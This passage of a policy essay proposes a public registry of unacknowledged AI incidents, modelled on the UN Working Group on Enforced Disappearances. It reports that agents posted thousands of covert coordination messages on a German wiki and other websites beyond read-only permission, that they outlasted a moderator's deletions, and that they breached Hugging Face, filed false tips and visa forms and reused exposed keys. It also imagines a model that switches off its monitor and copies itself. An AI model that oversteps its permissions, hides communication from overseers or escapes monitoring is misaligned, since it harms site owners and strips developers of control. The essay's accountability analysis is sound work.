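High Commissioner Volker Türk has called the Group's more than 62,000 cases "just the tip of a very large iceberg" (quoted in Global Issues, *Accountability for missing persons is ‘crucial’*, 2025). The Group cautions that a low number of registered cases in a region may reflect underreporting, often because families fear reprisals.

Fear affects who reports disappearances as well as how many people do. Relatives and organisations outside China submit most of the Chinese cases. In Gaza, many families could not report missing relatives because they were fleeing and trying to survive. Aua Baldé, a member of the Group, has said that disappearances across Africa are significantly underreported, according to *Families Still Waiting*, an article by Missing Voices, a Kenyan campaign against police killings and disappearances. Kenya has 99 cases on the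 list, and the Group has never clarified one.

Other families report disappearances, but their cases do not get onto the list. The Group has received hundreds of reports about Azerbaijani soldiers and local residents who disappeared in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict of the early 1990s. It could not register most of them because they contained too little information, so Armenia has only 38 outstanding cases.

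Country totals are therefore a bad way to rank governments. A state with an active network of victims' organisations may have more recorded cases than a more brutal state where nobody dares to report them. The same problem would arise with AI developers. A company whose agents leave recognisable traces, or whose products attract more researchers, would probably collect more entries than one whose agents are harder to identify.

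### How much difference it makes

The case for the Working Group rests partly on speed. When a letter reaches a foreign minister within days, the authorities learn that somebody outside the country knows the prisoner's name. The urgent requests of the Committee on Enforced Disappearances are a rough comparison. About a quarter of the people concerned had been found by February 2026, nearly four-fifths of them alive. That is encouraging, but some of them would surely have been found without a letter.

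The Group also keeps cases on record until a country's politics change. It first asked to visit Bangladesh in March 2013, and the government left three of its general allegations unanswered between 2011 and 2019. After a change of government in 2024, Bangladesh joined the Convention, set up a commission of inquiry into disappearances and agreed to a visit. In Syria, where the Group had 799 outstanding cases in May 2025, the new authorities have taken steps to create a national commission on missing persons. The Group did not bring about either change, but it had recorded names, dates and places that officials could use.

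The Working Group also helps the people who search for the disappeared. In January 2025 it trained more than 130 civil servants from Colombia's search unit for missing persons. It also gave Peru's justice ministry an opinion on draft rules for finding people who disappeared between 1980 and 2000.

Registration gives families some recognition, because it means an international body has accepted that their relative's disappearance needs an explanation. This matters a great deal when local officials deny that the arrest took place. But registration has few consequences for the state, and it does not tell the family where the person is.

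Governments can ignore the Working Group for years with almost no consequences. None of the nine governments that received the general allegations in its 2025 report had replied, although the Group sent at least two of the letters only a few weeks before publishing the report. Egypt had still not answered the September 2023 allegation about people who repeatedly disappear and reappear. Kenya invited the Group in August 2020, seven years after the Group first asked to visit, but then postponed the visit planned for March 2022 and has not agreed to new dates.

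When a government does not cooperate, the Group cannot take an individual case to a higher body. The Committee has one further option under the Convention. In March 2026 it asked the UN Secretary-General to refer the situation in Mexico urgently to the General Assembly (Plachta 2026, *UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances Refers Mexico to the UN General Assembly*). The referral asks the Assembly to consider measures to support Mexico, not to punish it.

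Supporters may also hope that the prospect of a UN letter deters officials from abducting people. The statistics cannot show whether it does, because an abduction that an official decided against leaves no record. The Group reports a rise in short-term disappearances in every region. This may be because some security services now release people sooner, expecting questions. But they may equally be abducting more people, or families may have become better at reporting disappearances.

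The letters' effect on people who have already disappeared is nearly as hard to measure. A researcher could compare reported and unreported cases, but nobody has a complete list of the unreported ones. The two sets of cases would also differ from the start. Families who report cases may have better lawyers and more contacts, which could help them find a relative whether or not the Group sent a letter. Or they may report because everything else has failed, in which case the Group would receive the hardest cases and its results would understate its effect.

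## Deciding which AI incidents count as unacknowledged

A family that reports a disappearance to the Working Group already knows that someone is missing. The keeper of an AI registry would often have less evidence, perhaps a few strange entries in a server log. Before writing to a developer, the keeper would have to decide whether the event was an incident and whether the developer had already acknowledged it.

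### What an outsider can call an incident

The US government defines a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

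This definition suits a developer, which can compare an agent's actions with its instructions, but an outsider sees only the actions. If an agent tries several passwords on a library's login page, the librarian cannot tell whether it is following its instructions, but does know that the library never gave permission. The registry could therefore admit an event if the affected party did not authorise the activity or can point to harm, and leave the developer to explain what the agent's instructions were.

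The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A registry could rarely apply that exclusion at the start, again because outsiders cannot see the instructions. It should still reject cases where evidence already shows that a customer deliberately used a model to do harm. Otherwise the list would fill up with ordinary frauds committed with chatbots, for which the fraudster is more responsible than the developer. Near misses would rarely qualify, because most leave no trace outside the company.

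### What counts as acknowledgement

A developer acknowledges an incident when it states publicly that the event happened and that its model was responsible. It should not have to explain the cause or accept legal liability. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, so requiring a full account would give developers a reason to say nothing. The Working Group makes a similar compromise with governments.

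The statement must be specific enough for an outsider to match it to an event. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts its models' behaviour into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic says that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they asked not to be named. Those are good reasons, but a charity that found an odd submission on its site could not tell from the report whether Anthropic meant that one. The registry should accept an anonymised disclosure if the affected party, or the developer in a private reply, confirms that it covers the event.

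Sometimes another organisation publishes the facts before the developer does. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise it had given to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. The institute had run the exercise, so it knew which model was responsible. When the tester that ran an exercise names the model and the developer does not dispute it, a registry has very little left to ask and could reasonably leave the case off its list.

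### Six situations

A developer that has made no adequate public statement could be in any of six situations. The registry might treat them as follows.

| The developer's situation | On the public list? | Label on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know of the event | Yes, if the registry has written and the developer has not answered in time | No reply |
| Knows and has told no one | Yes, on the same condition | No reply |
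| Has told only an authority or the affected party | Yes, once publication would not expose an unrepaired weakness | Privately notified |
| Has disclosed part of it | Only for a separate event that it left out | Partly disclosed |
| Disputes that its model was responsible | Yes, if the evidence still points to its model | Attribution disputed |
| Denies that anything happened | Yes, if someone outside the company has a record of the event | Event disputed |

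Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that has reported no incident is unaware of one or has kept it secret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a company can miss an incident even while looking for it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and on 30 July disclosed three break-ins at outside organisations. In August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, it came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

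Companies that run AI services also depend on people to notice incidents their software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A registry would probably receive reports of some incidents that the developer did not know about.

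The registry should therefore measure a developer's silence from the day the developer receives the registry's letter, regardless of when the incident happened. Outsiders cannot show what the developer knew before then, but once the letter arrives, the developer at least knows that someone is asking. If the registry kept each case private for a fixed period, a developer that investigated and publicly confirmed the incident within that period would never appear on the list. The drawback is that the registry would treat a developer that had hidden an incident for a year as leniently as one that had just heard of it.

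Private notification is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes how a developer may voluntarily and informally brief a government agency, for instance on an emerging threat or early findings from internal tests. Such a briefing may help the agency, but a website owner still does not learn from it whose agent was on the site. The case should stay on the list until someone tells the owner and the public.

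If the developer has told the affected party about the incident, that party has its answer and may want to keep the matter private. The Working Group drops a case when the family freely asks it to. A registry could do the same for a private person or a small firm, and it should leave out the name of any organisation that asks. It should be slower to drop a case at the request of a government agency, because the agency may only want to avoid embarrassment and its systems often hold other people's data.

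A developer that has admitted an event but not explained it has still acknowledged it. Counting such partial disclosures as unacknowledged incidents could easily turn the registry into a list of complaints about the quality of company reports. A separate event that the developer left out does count as unacknowledged. If the victim of the January break-in had come to the registry in early August, its case would have qualified, even though Anthropic had just published a report on three similar cases.

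A developer that disputes responsibility may well be right, because several companies train capable agents and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published. Argentina's government, by contrast, controlled the police and the prisons, so its claim to have no record of a prisoner deserved little trust. The registry should print the denial next to the allegation and remove the developer's name if the evidence supports the denial. Where the evidence never pointed to a particular company, as with Transluce's entry on the newspaper archives, no identified developer has failed to acknowledge the event, so it belongs in a separate file of unexplained activity.

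If the developer denies that anything happened, the registry needs a record that the developer does not control, such as the affected party's logs or a wiki's public edit history. Without one, the registry would be publishing one party's claim against the other's denial. The Working Group often does this, but it can justify this because a life may be at stake.

### A false tip, 20 visa applications and a hidden training failure

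On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for the Philadelphia police. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's entry in the site's form: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area, and it left the name and contact fields blank.

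According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic had detected it only in late September.

In less than three months the case passed through three of the six situations. Anthropic did not know of the tip, then knew but had not told the police, then had told the police but not the public. A registry would not have listed the case at any of these stages, because no outsider had any reason to file it until 7 October, and Anthropic acknowledged it by publishing its report on 9 October. The evidence was in the website's records the whole time, but a vague, unsigned tip about a murder is normal for such a website, and nothing in the wording pointed to an AI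 model.

The harm was small because the tip was labeled as spam. A more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person, and they would have had even less reason to suspect that it came from a model. A registry that relies on outsiders noticing something odd will tend to miss incidents in which a model imitates a person well.

Anthropic had also acknowledged the visa applications by the time the public heard of them. According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, the department processed none of them, and Anthropic contacted the department on 8 October. Anthropic's public report the next day did not identify the department. White House officials had told the company that they expected "immediate and full transparency"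 towards the public as well as the organisations involved. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a request for anonymity from those organisations.

Anthropic's report and the official's account together are specific enough to count as acknowledgement, so the case does not belong on the list. However, it is unclear whether the 20 applications should count as 20 incidents, two, or one. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled whether to count a recurring failure once or many times.

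The registry could open one case for each combination of developer, affected party and type of conduct, and record the number and dates of the events in it. The visa applications would then be one case with 20 events. The Working Group counts every person separately because each person's fate has to be established, but one explanation would probably cover all 20 forms. Counting the forms separately would also make Anthropic look far worse than a company whose agent had committed a single, much more damaging break-in. If the same behaviour affected several organisations, each should have its own case because each needs an answer it can check, though one letter could cover all the cases.

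If a consular official had noticed the odd application in May and somehow connected it with Anthropic, a letter from a registry in June might have prompted the company to look, and the 19 applications in August might never have happened. This is optimistic, since an incomplete visa form is no easier to trace than an unsigned tip.

For the third case, suppose that a model in training switches off the software that monitors it and copies part of itself to another machine inside the company. Engineers discover the copy, delete it and tell nobody outside the company. Under the federal guidance, this is clearly a control incident, and many safety researchers would find it more alarming than anything that happened in Philadelphia. But the registry could not include it, because there is no outside evidence of it, such as a strange message to a website or another company's lost data.

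The registry should keep its rule and not accept rumours about training failures, even though the list would then leave out some of the most serious incidents. A developer cannot disprove a rumour without opening its records, and a competitor could easily start one. If an employee brought a document out of the company, the incident could qualify, because a record would then exist outside the developer's control. The registry would have to check that the document was genuine. It should insist on knowing the source's identity but, like the Working Group, could keep it confidential.

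### Where the comparison with disappearances breaks

When armed men took Silvia Corazza de Sánchez in Buenos Aires, her family knew she was gone, whatever the police claimed about their records. Disappearances like hers are known before any official admits to the arrest, but an AI incident may be unknown to everyone, including the developer and the organisation it affected. The registry therefore would not know how many unacknowledged incidents it had missed.

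The Working Group's totals are incomplete because frightened or displaced families do not report, but a determined researcher could in principle go from village to village and count the missing. No similar count is possible for AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the absence of a type of incident from a database as a limit of detection and reporting, not a guarantee that no harm occurred. For the same reason, a developer would have no grounds for advertising that it has no entries on the registry's list.

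A developer's refusal to acknowledge an incident also differs from a state's refusal to acknowledge a disappearance. The state's refusal is part of the wrong, since it has no good reason to conceal from a mother that it is holding her daughter. A developer may have a good reason to keep quiet for a while. Most incidents so far seem to fall below the legal thresholds for reporting, and a hasty announcement could alert attackers to a weakness that the affected organisation has not yet fixed.

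The registry should use "unacknowledged" to describe the public record, without implying anything about the developer's motive, and should explain this in every entry. Security is a better reason for leaving out details than for saying nothing. Anthropic's October report, for example, described the behaviour but withheld the names. A developer that asks the registry to delay publication for security reasons should say when those reasons will no longer apply, for instance once the affected organisation has fixed the flaw. Without such a limit, almost any incident involving a computer could stay off the list indefinitely.

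### Databases, mandatory reports and whistleblowers

Three well-known public collections of AI incidents use different definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues compare:

- *The AI Incident Database* covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It has a leaderboard of submitters to encourage people to send more reports.
- *AIAAIC*, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, covers sudden events that become public and cause harm or could cause it. It also accepts submissions.
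- *The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor*, run by an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, searches reputable news media. Its definition requires actual harm, such as injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights.

All three depend heavily on events that someone has already made public. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports. Abraham and colleagues caution that it under-represents minor events and over-represents prominent ones. Reporting can also be slow, with an average delay of 170 days for the 75 self-driving car incidents they analysed.

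The false tip could have entered these collections only after Anthropic and the police had spoken about it, and it might not meet the OECD's definition even now because it did so little harm. For the registry, press coverage would be neither necessary nor sufficient, and an incident that the developer had confirmed would not qualify however much attention it received. The larger difference is that the registry would ask the developer to respond to each incident it admitted, which these databases do not do.

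Mandatory reporting relies on the developer to supply the information, and the public may never see it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Such a system can capture a hidden training failure, provided that the company recognises the incident, judges that it meets the threshold and obeys the law. The registry would be most useful when one of those conditions fails and someone outside the company has noticed something wrong.

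Whistleblower channels can reveal the same failure without the company's cooperation. An employee may know which model was responsible and who decided to keep quiet, which a website owner can rarely know. But employees risk their jobs and may face legal action for disclosing confidential records, so they need lawyers and legal protection that a small registry could not provide. The registry should refer them to an organisation that can provide both, and open a case only if they still want one.

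### An admission checklist

The keeper could put seven questions to each report before writing to the developer.

1. *Source.* Has the source given its name to the registry, even if it wants the name kept confidential?
2. *Event.* Does the report say what happened, roughly when, and to whose system, data or interests?
3. *Authorisation or harm.* Did the activity go beyond what the affected party allowed, or did it cause harm? If the evidence shows that a customer deliberately used the model to do it, reject the report.
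4. *Outside record.* Is there a log, message, edit history or document that the developer does not control?
5. *Developer.* Does the evidence point to one company's model? If not, put the report in the file of unexplained activity.
6. *Acknowledgement.* Has the developer already confirmed this event in public, in terms specific enough to match? If so, there is no case to open.
7. *Duplication.* Is there already a case for the same developer, affected party and type of conduct? If so, add the event to that case.

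A report that passes screening becomes a case, and the registry's keeper writes privately to the developer. If the developer has not acknowledged the incident by the deadline, the keeper adds the case to the public list, unless publishing it would expose an unfixed weakness.

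## Finding cases when no family files them

Families do four jobs for the Working Group that an AI registry would have to assign to someone else. They notice that someone is missing, consent to the filing of the case, check the government's answer, and keep asking. In some Argentine cases, they have been asking since the 1970s.

No single group would do all four for AI incidents. In the wiki incident of 2026, a website moderator, independent researchers, company insiders, reporters, volunteers and members of Congress each did part of the work.

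### The wiki incident

In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks started using DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents apparently had permission to read the web but not to post on it. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates their first successful message to 24 May and the busiest period to 16–22 June.

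Business Today (2026) reports that the wiki's moderator noticed spam on 2 June and began deleting pages later that month. The agents created backup pages, and on 19 June one of them warned the others that someone seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order. The moderator noticed the event almost as quickly as a family would, but there is no sign that he or she connected it with OpenAI or complained publicly.

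The two people who made the connection had no stake in the site. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who had turned to AI research, were searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September). About half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

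Von Arx, Byrd and two other researchers, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They published their findings on the day of the Reuters story, along with a tool for searching the messages. Larsen put the total at about 18,000 posts. The evidence survived the moderator's cleanup because the wiki kept a copy of what people deleted, which many websites don't do.

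### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of it, though there are two main clues. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI reached the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the agents stopped posting. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers concluded employees had probably discovered the activity and shut it down. Separately, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

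The visits suggest somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki by 22 June, 75 days before the company's public confirmation. They do not show whether any executive knew that early, and "weeks" before 4 September could mean August. The company could resolve this by publishing a date.

Before the report came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond properly to findings it had not seen, which Reuters and the researchers had declined to share. The spokesperson also said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that breach. This is a fair reason for leaving it out of that report, but it does not explain why OpenAI had not published a separate one.

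The table lists what OpenAI told different audiences.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | The public | Its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack |
| 26 August | The public | A technical report on that attack, which did not mention the wiki |
| 31 August | Members of Congress | A footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" |
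| By 7 September | The European Commission | An incident report on the wiki, received on an undisclosed date |
| 5 September | The public | Confirmation of the "wiki incident" |

The reply to Congress is the hardest to defend, because lawmakers had asked about such events. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members sent OpenAI 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In question 13, they asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model or agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, specifically including during training and evaluation. In the same question, they asked how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public.

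Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the footnote neither described nor counted the earlier activities. The footnote's dates fit the wiki incident, but even if it referred to that incident, readers could not have known that it meant a German website, so it would not have met the registry's test for acknowledgement. Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up. An agent with permission only to read has plainly crossed a boundary when it writes thousands of messages, though OpenAI might answer that the question's examples, such as obtaining credentials or evading monitoring, do not include posting on a wiki.

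The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, a regulator knew about the incident while Congress and the public did not. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category.

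Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Publicity in June might have forced the company to tighten its controls before the attack in July. But according to Casar, the evaluations continued even after OpenAI's own security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. A registry's letter in June might not have stopped them either.

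### The sites that volunteers found

Others began searching within hours of the report's publication. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most finds were only a handful of posts, and that the volunteers had not yet linked most of the new sites to any company.

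For Reuters, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. They could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to had counted more than 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, had found 18, and Von Arx's group had found 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. Several investigators also found traces in link-shortening services at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

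Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, discovered that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI crime statistics site. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that the data was public and that the agents did not break into a private database. The owners still had an interest in knowing that their keys had been used, and they could hardly have found out on their own.

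The owners of these sites did not act as families do. Neither Vanderbilt nor any of the owners of the small sites answered Reuters, and Toronto said it was looking into the matter. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, did speak to Reuters. He said OpenAI had not contacted him, and preferred not to say whether he had been in touch with the authorities. The harm to each site was small, and some of the owners may not have looked at their sites for years.

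If the registry copied the Working Group's rule on consent, it would have to reject most of these cases. It could instead accept a case from public evidence without the site owner's consent, as long as someone had tried to contact the owner. The rule can be looser here because the owner of a public message board from 2008 mostly lacks the claim to privacy that a missing person's relatives have. The registry should still require consent before using an owner's private logs or publishing details that would expose a weakness in the site.

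Outsiders probably found only a minority of the affected organisations. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations whose websites its agents had misused in training and testing, including four Australian government bodies. Some of those notices may concern activity that the volunteers were not looking for. But OpenAI could start from its own agents' activity, while the volunteers had to guess where on the internet to look next.

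Publishing one case can also help other affected parties recognise their own. Bot Mutiny reports that the Wikimedia Foundation investigated whether agents had "similarly affected" its sites. Almost all the edits it found were tests, on pages that ordinary readers would not see. It also found heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May, five months before it published its findings. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that some edits were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Wikimedia put a list of the edits online, so others can check its work.

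Each public entry in the registry could likewise include the account names, repeated phrases and dates that would help a website owner search old records. Pranksters could then imitate those traces, so a match would be a reason to look further but not proof.

### Who could replace the family

Six groups could supply some of what families do for the Working Group.

| Group | What they can see | Why they would report | Why they might stop |
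|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Their own logs, edits and outages | To repair the damage and find out who caused it | The harm is small, or they settle privately |
| Outside researchers | Traces on the public internet | Concern about safety, curiosity, professional credit | Funding ends, or agents leave fewer traces |
| Evaluators with access | Transcripts and staff, within agreed limits | Publishing findings is part of their work | Their access ends, or they fear losing it |
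| Employees | Internal records and discussions | Conscience, or frustration with managers | They risk their jobs and legal action |
| Regulators and legislators | Company reports and replies to formal questions | Legal duties and public pressure | Secrecy rules, elections, other priorities |
| Journalists | What insiders, researchers and victims show them | Public interest and the value of an exclusive | The story stops being news |

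Evaluators have the best view of a developer's records, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. After the Hugging Face breach, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on 7–13 July, and earlier incidents from training were out of scope. Even on Casar's account, in which their window opened on 26 June, the wiki activity fell outside it because it had ended four days earlier.

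Redwood took no payment for this work, but David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that such groups depend entirely on OpenAI's discretion for access and want to stay on good terms with it. Some outside testers have still reported findings that are awkward for developers. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as those by Anthropic's model. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, identified another incident.

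Lawmakers can ask companies broad questions in public, but the companies may not answer them fully. Casar also wrote to Anthropic, which did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). A week after Casar's letters, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every website its agents had used to coordinate and to say when it first knew that they might have used other sites. A registry would ask the same questions, but a senator has many other matters to pursue and may lose the next election.

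Journalists probably did the most to speed up OpenAI's confirmation. Reuters had the researchers' evidence and sources inside the company, and the confirmation came a day after its story. A registry could not count on the same attention for the fifteenth affected wiki. It also should not fill the gap by automatically turning news reports into cases. The OECD's monitor has two AI-generated entries for the wiki incident, and both give the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) places the start in May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. If a registry keeper wrote to OpenAI with either date, the company could truthfully reply that it had no record of such an event.

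The registry could divide the family's four jobs as follows:

- *Noticing.* The keeper should search for incidents as well as wait for reports. The Working Group had no staff to do this in 1981, but Wiedermann-Möller could do some of it with an AI agent in a few hours. Someone other than the searcher should then decide whether to admit the case, because people tend to believe in their own discoveries.
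- *Consent.* The affected party should control its private evidence, but not a case that rests on public pages.
- *Checking the answer.* The keeper should ask both the affected party and whoever found the incident to comment on the developer's reply. If a developer admitted to 200 edits on DseWiki, anyone with the researchers' data could object.
- *Persisting.* The keeper should do this itself, and find a new source when the original one loses interest, as the Working Group tries to do.

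A good archive may be better than a family's memory for checking answers, because relatives grow old and can become afraid to contradict the authorities, while a saved copy of a wiki's edit history stays the same. The keeper should copy the history on the day a report arrives, in case the site closes or the owner deletes it.

This arrangement would work best for incidents like the one on DseWiki, where agents wrote thousands of messages in public and many came close to saying whom they worked for. An agent that quietly copied a file from a small company's server might leave no trace a volunteer could find.

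### Victims who press their own claims

In some AI incidents, an affected party speaks up, as a family would. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent, but it did not yet know whose. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, and only later learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged this on 21 July.

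Hugging Face noticed the break-in, announced it and kept the evidence. It reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. A registry would have had little to add in the five days before OpenAI's acknowledgement. But Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who can analyse an attack. The moderator of DseWiki spent hours deleting messages and does not seem to have had anyone to send them to.

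Public bodies have complained too. Australia's government objected strongly to the delay over its Medicare portal. It could press for an explanation, but it could not have filed the case because it first learned of the breach from OpenAI. A government that hears about an incident late may still be an excellent source for the rest of the case, since it has lawyers, technical staff and a public to answer to.

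Families are also suing AI companies over deaths and other harms that they attribute to chatbots. These families are the closest match to those who file cases with the Working Group. A bereaved parent knows about the death, may have the conversations on the child's phone, and has a strong reason to pursue the case. But these disputes are usually about whether the chatbot caused the death and whether the company is liable, not whether the conversation took place. If the company accepts that its model wrote the messages, a court is a better place to settle the dispute than a registry of unacknowledged incidents.

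A lawsuit can also compel evidence that a registry can only request. Steptoe explains that the federal rule on which documents each side must hand over may cover the notes that AI agents write to one another.

Relying on lawsuits has a weakness, because plaintiffs sue over their own losses. A company that has recovered its costs, or a family that has accepted compensation, has no duty to keep seeking answers for everyone else. They may also agree to stay silent in a settlement. Nobody should blame them for this, but it can leave the public without an answer. The registry should not count a private settlement as acknowledgement, and it should keep a case open after one if the case rests on public evidence. If the case depends on the plaintiff's private records, the registry may have to drop it.

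Other organisations sometimes sue when the direct victim does not. According to Bot Mutiny, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But few people will pay a lawyer over 30 edits that agents made to an old chemistry wiki. The registry would be most useful for incidents like that, which are minor for each owner but together form a pattern that matters to everyone.

### Employees and the law

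Employees can reveal facts that outsiders cannot find, such as when a company first knew about an incident. Four people told Reuters that attempts to investigate agent activity more widely had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. In his letter, Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

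An employee who took such information to a private registry would have uncertain legal protection:

- *California.* The state's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits retaliation against employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An older state law protects a wider range of workers who report suspected illegality to the government.
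- *The European Union.* Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect workers who report inside the company or to an authority. They can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if official channels failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.
- *US federal law.* The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers to federal authorities or Congress. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes a severe gap in the existing law, because the main corporate whistleblower statutes do not cover AI safety disclosures.

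The wiki incident killed nobody, cost far less than $1 billion, and may have broken no reporting rule, so a Californian engineer who told the registry about it in July would have had little legal protection. The EU's protection for public disclosure is more promising, but a confidential message to a registry might not count as public disclosure, and the engineer would still need reasonable grounds to believe that OpenAI had broken the law.

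Contracts may also deter staff from reporting incidents. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to regulators. The Press Herald (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees that May. NDTV (2024) reported an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

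Non-disparagement terms restrict criticism, but confidentiality terms matter more to the registry because they restrict disclosure of the facts it needs. An employee who is free to say that OpenAI handled an incident badly may still break a confidentiality term by sending someone the logs.

OpenAI (2026) now publishes its policy on raising concerns, which it says protects employees' right to make protected disclosures. The policy covers violations of law and intentional violations of company policy on AI safety, and it prohibits retaliation. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, had worried that the legal team could have conflicts of interest, so it welcomed a separate procedure for safety concerns and a larger role for the compliance team. It could not tell whether the experts reviewing those concerns would come from outside the company. These provisions do not give employees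 permission to write to a registry.

### What the registry could promise a source

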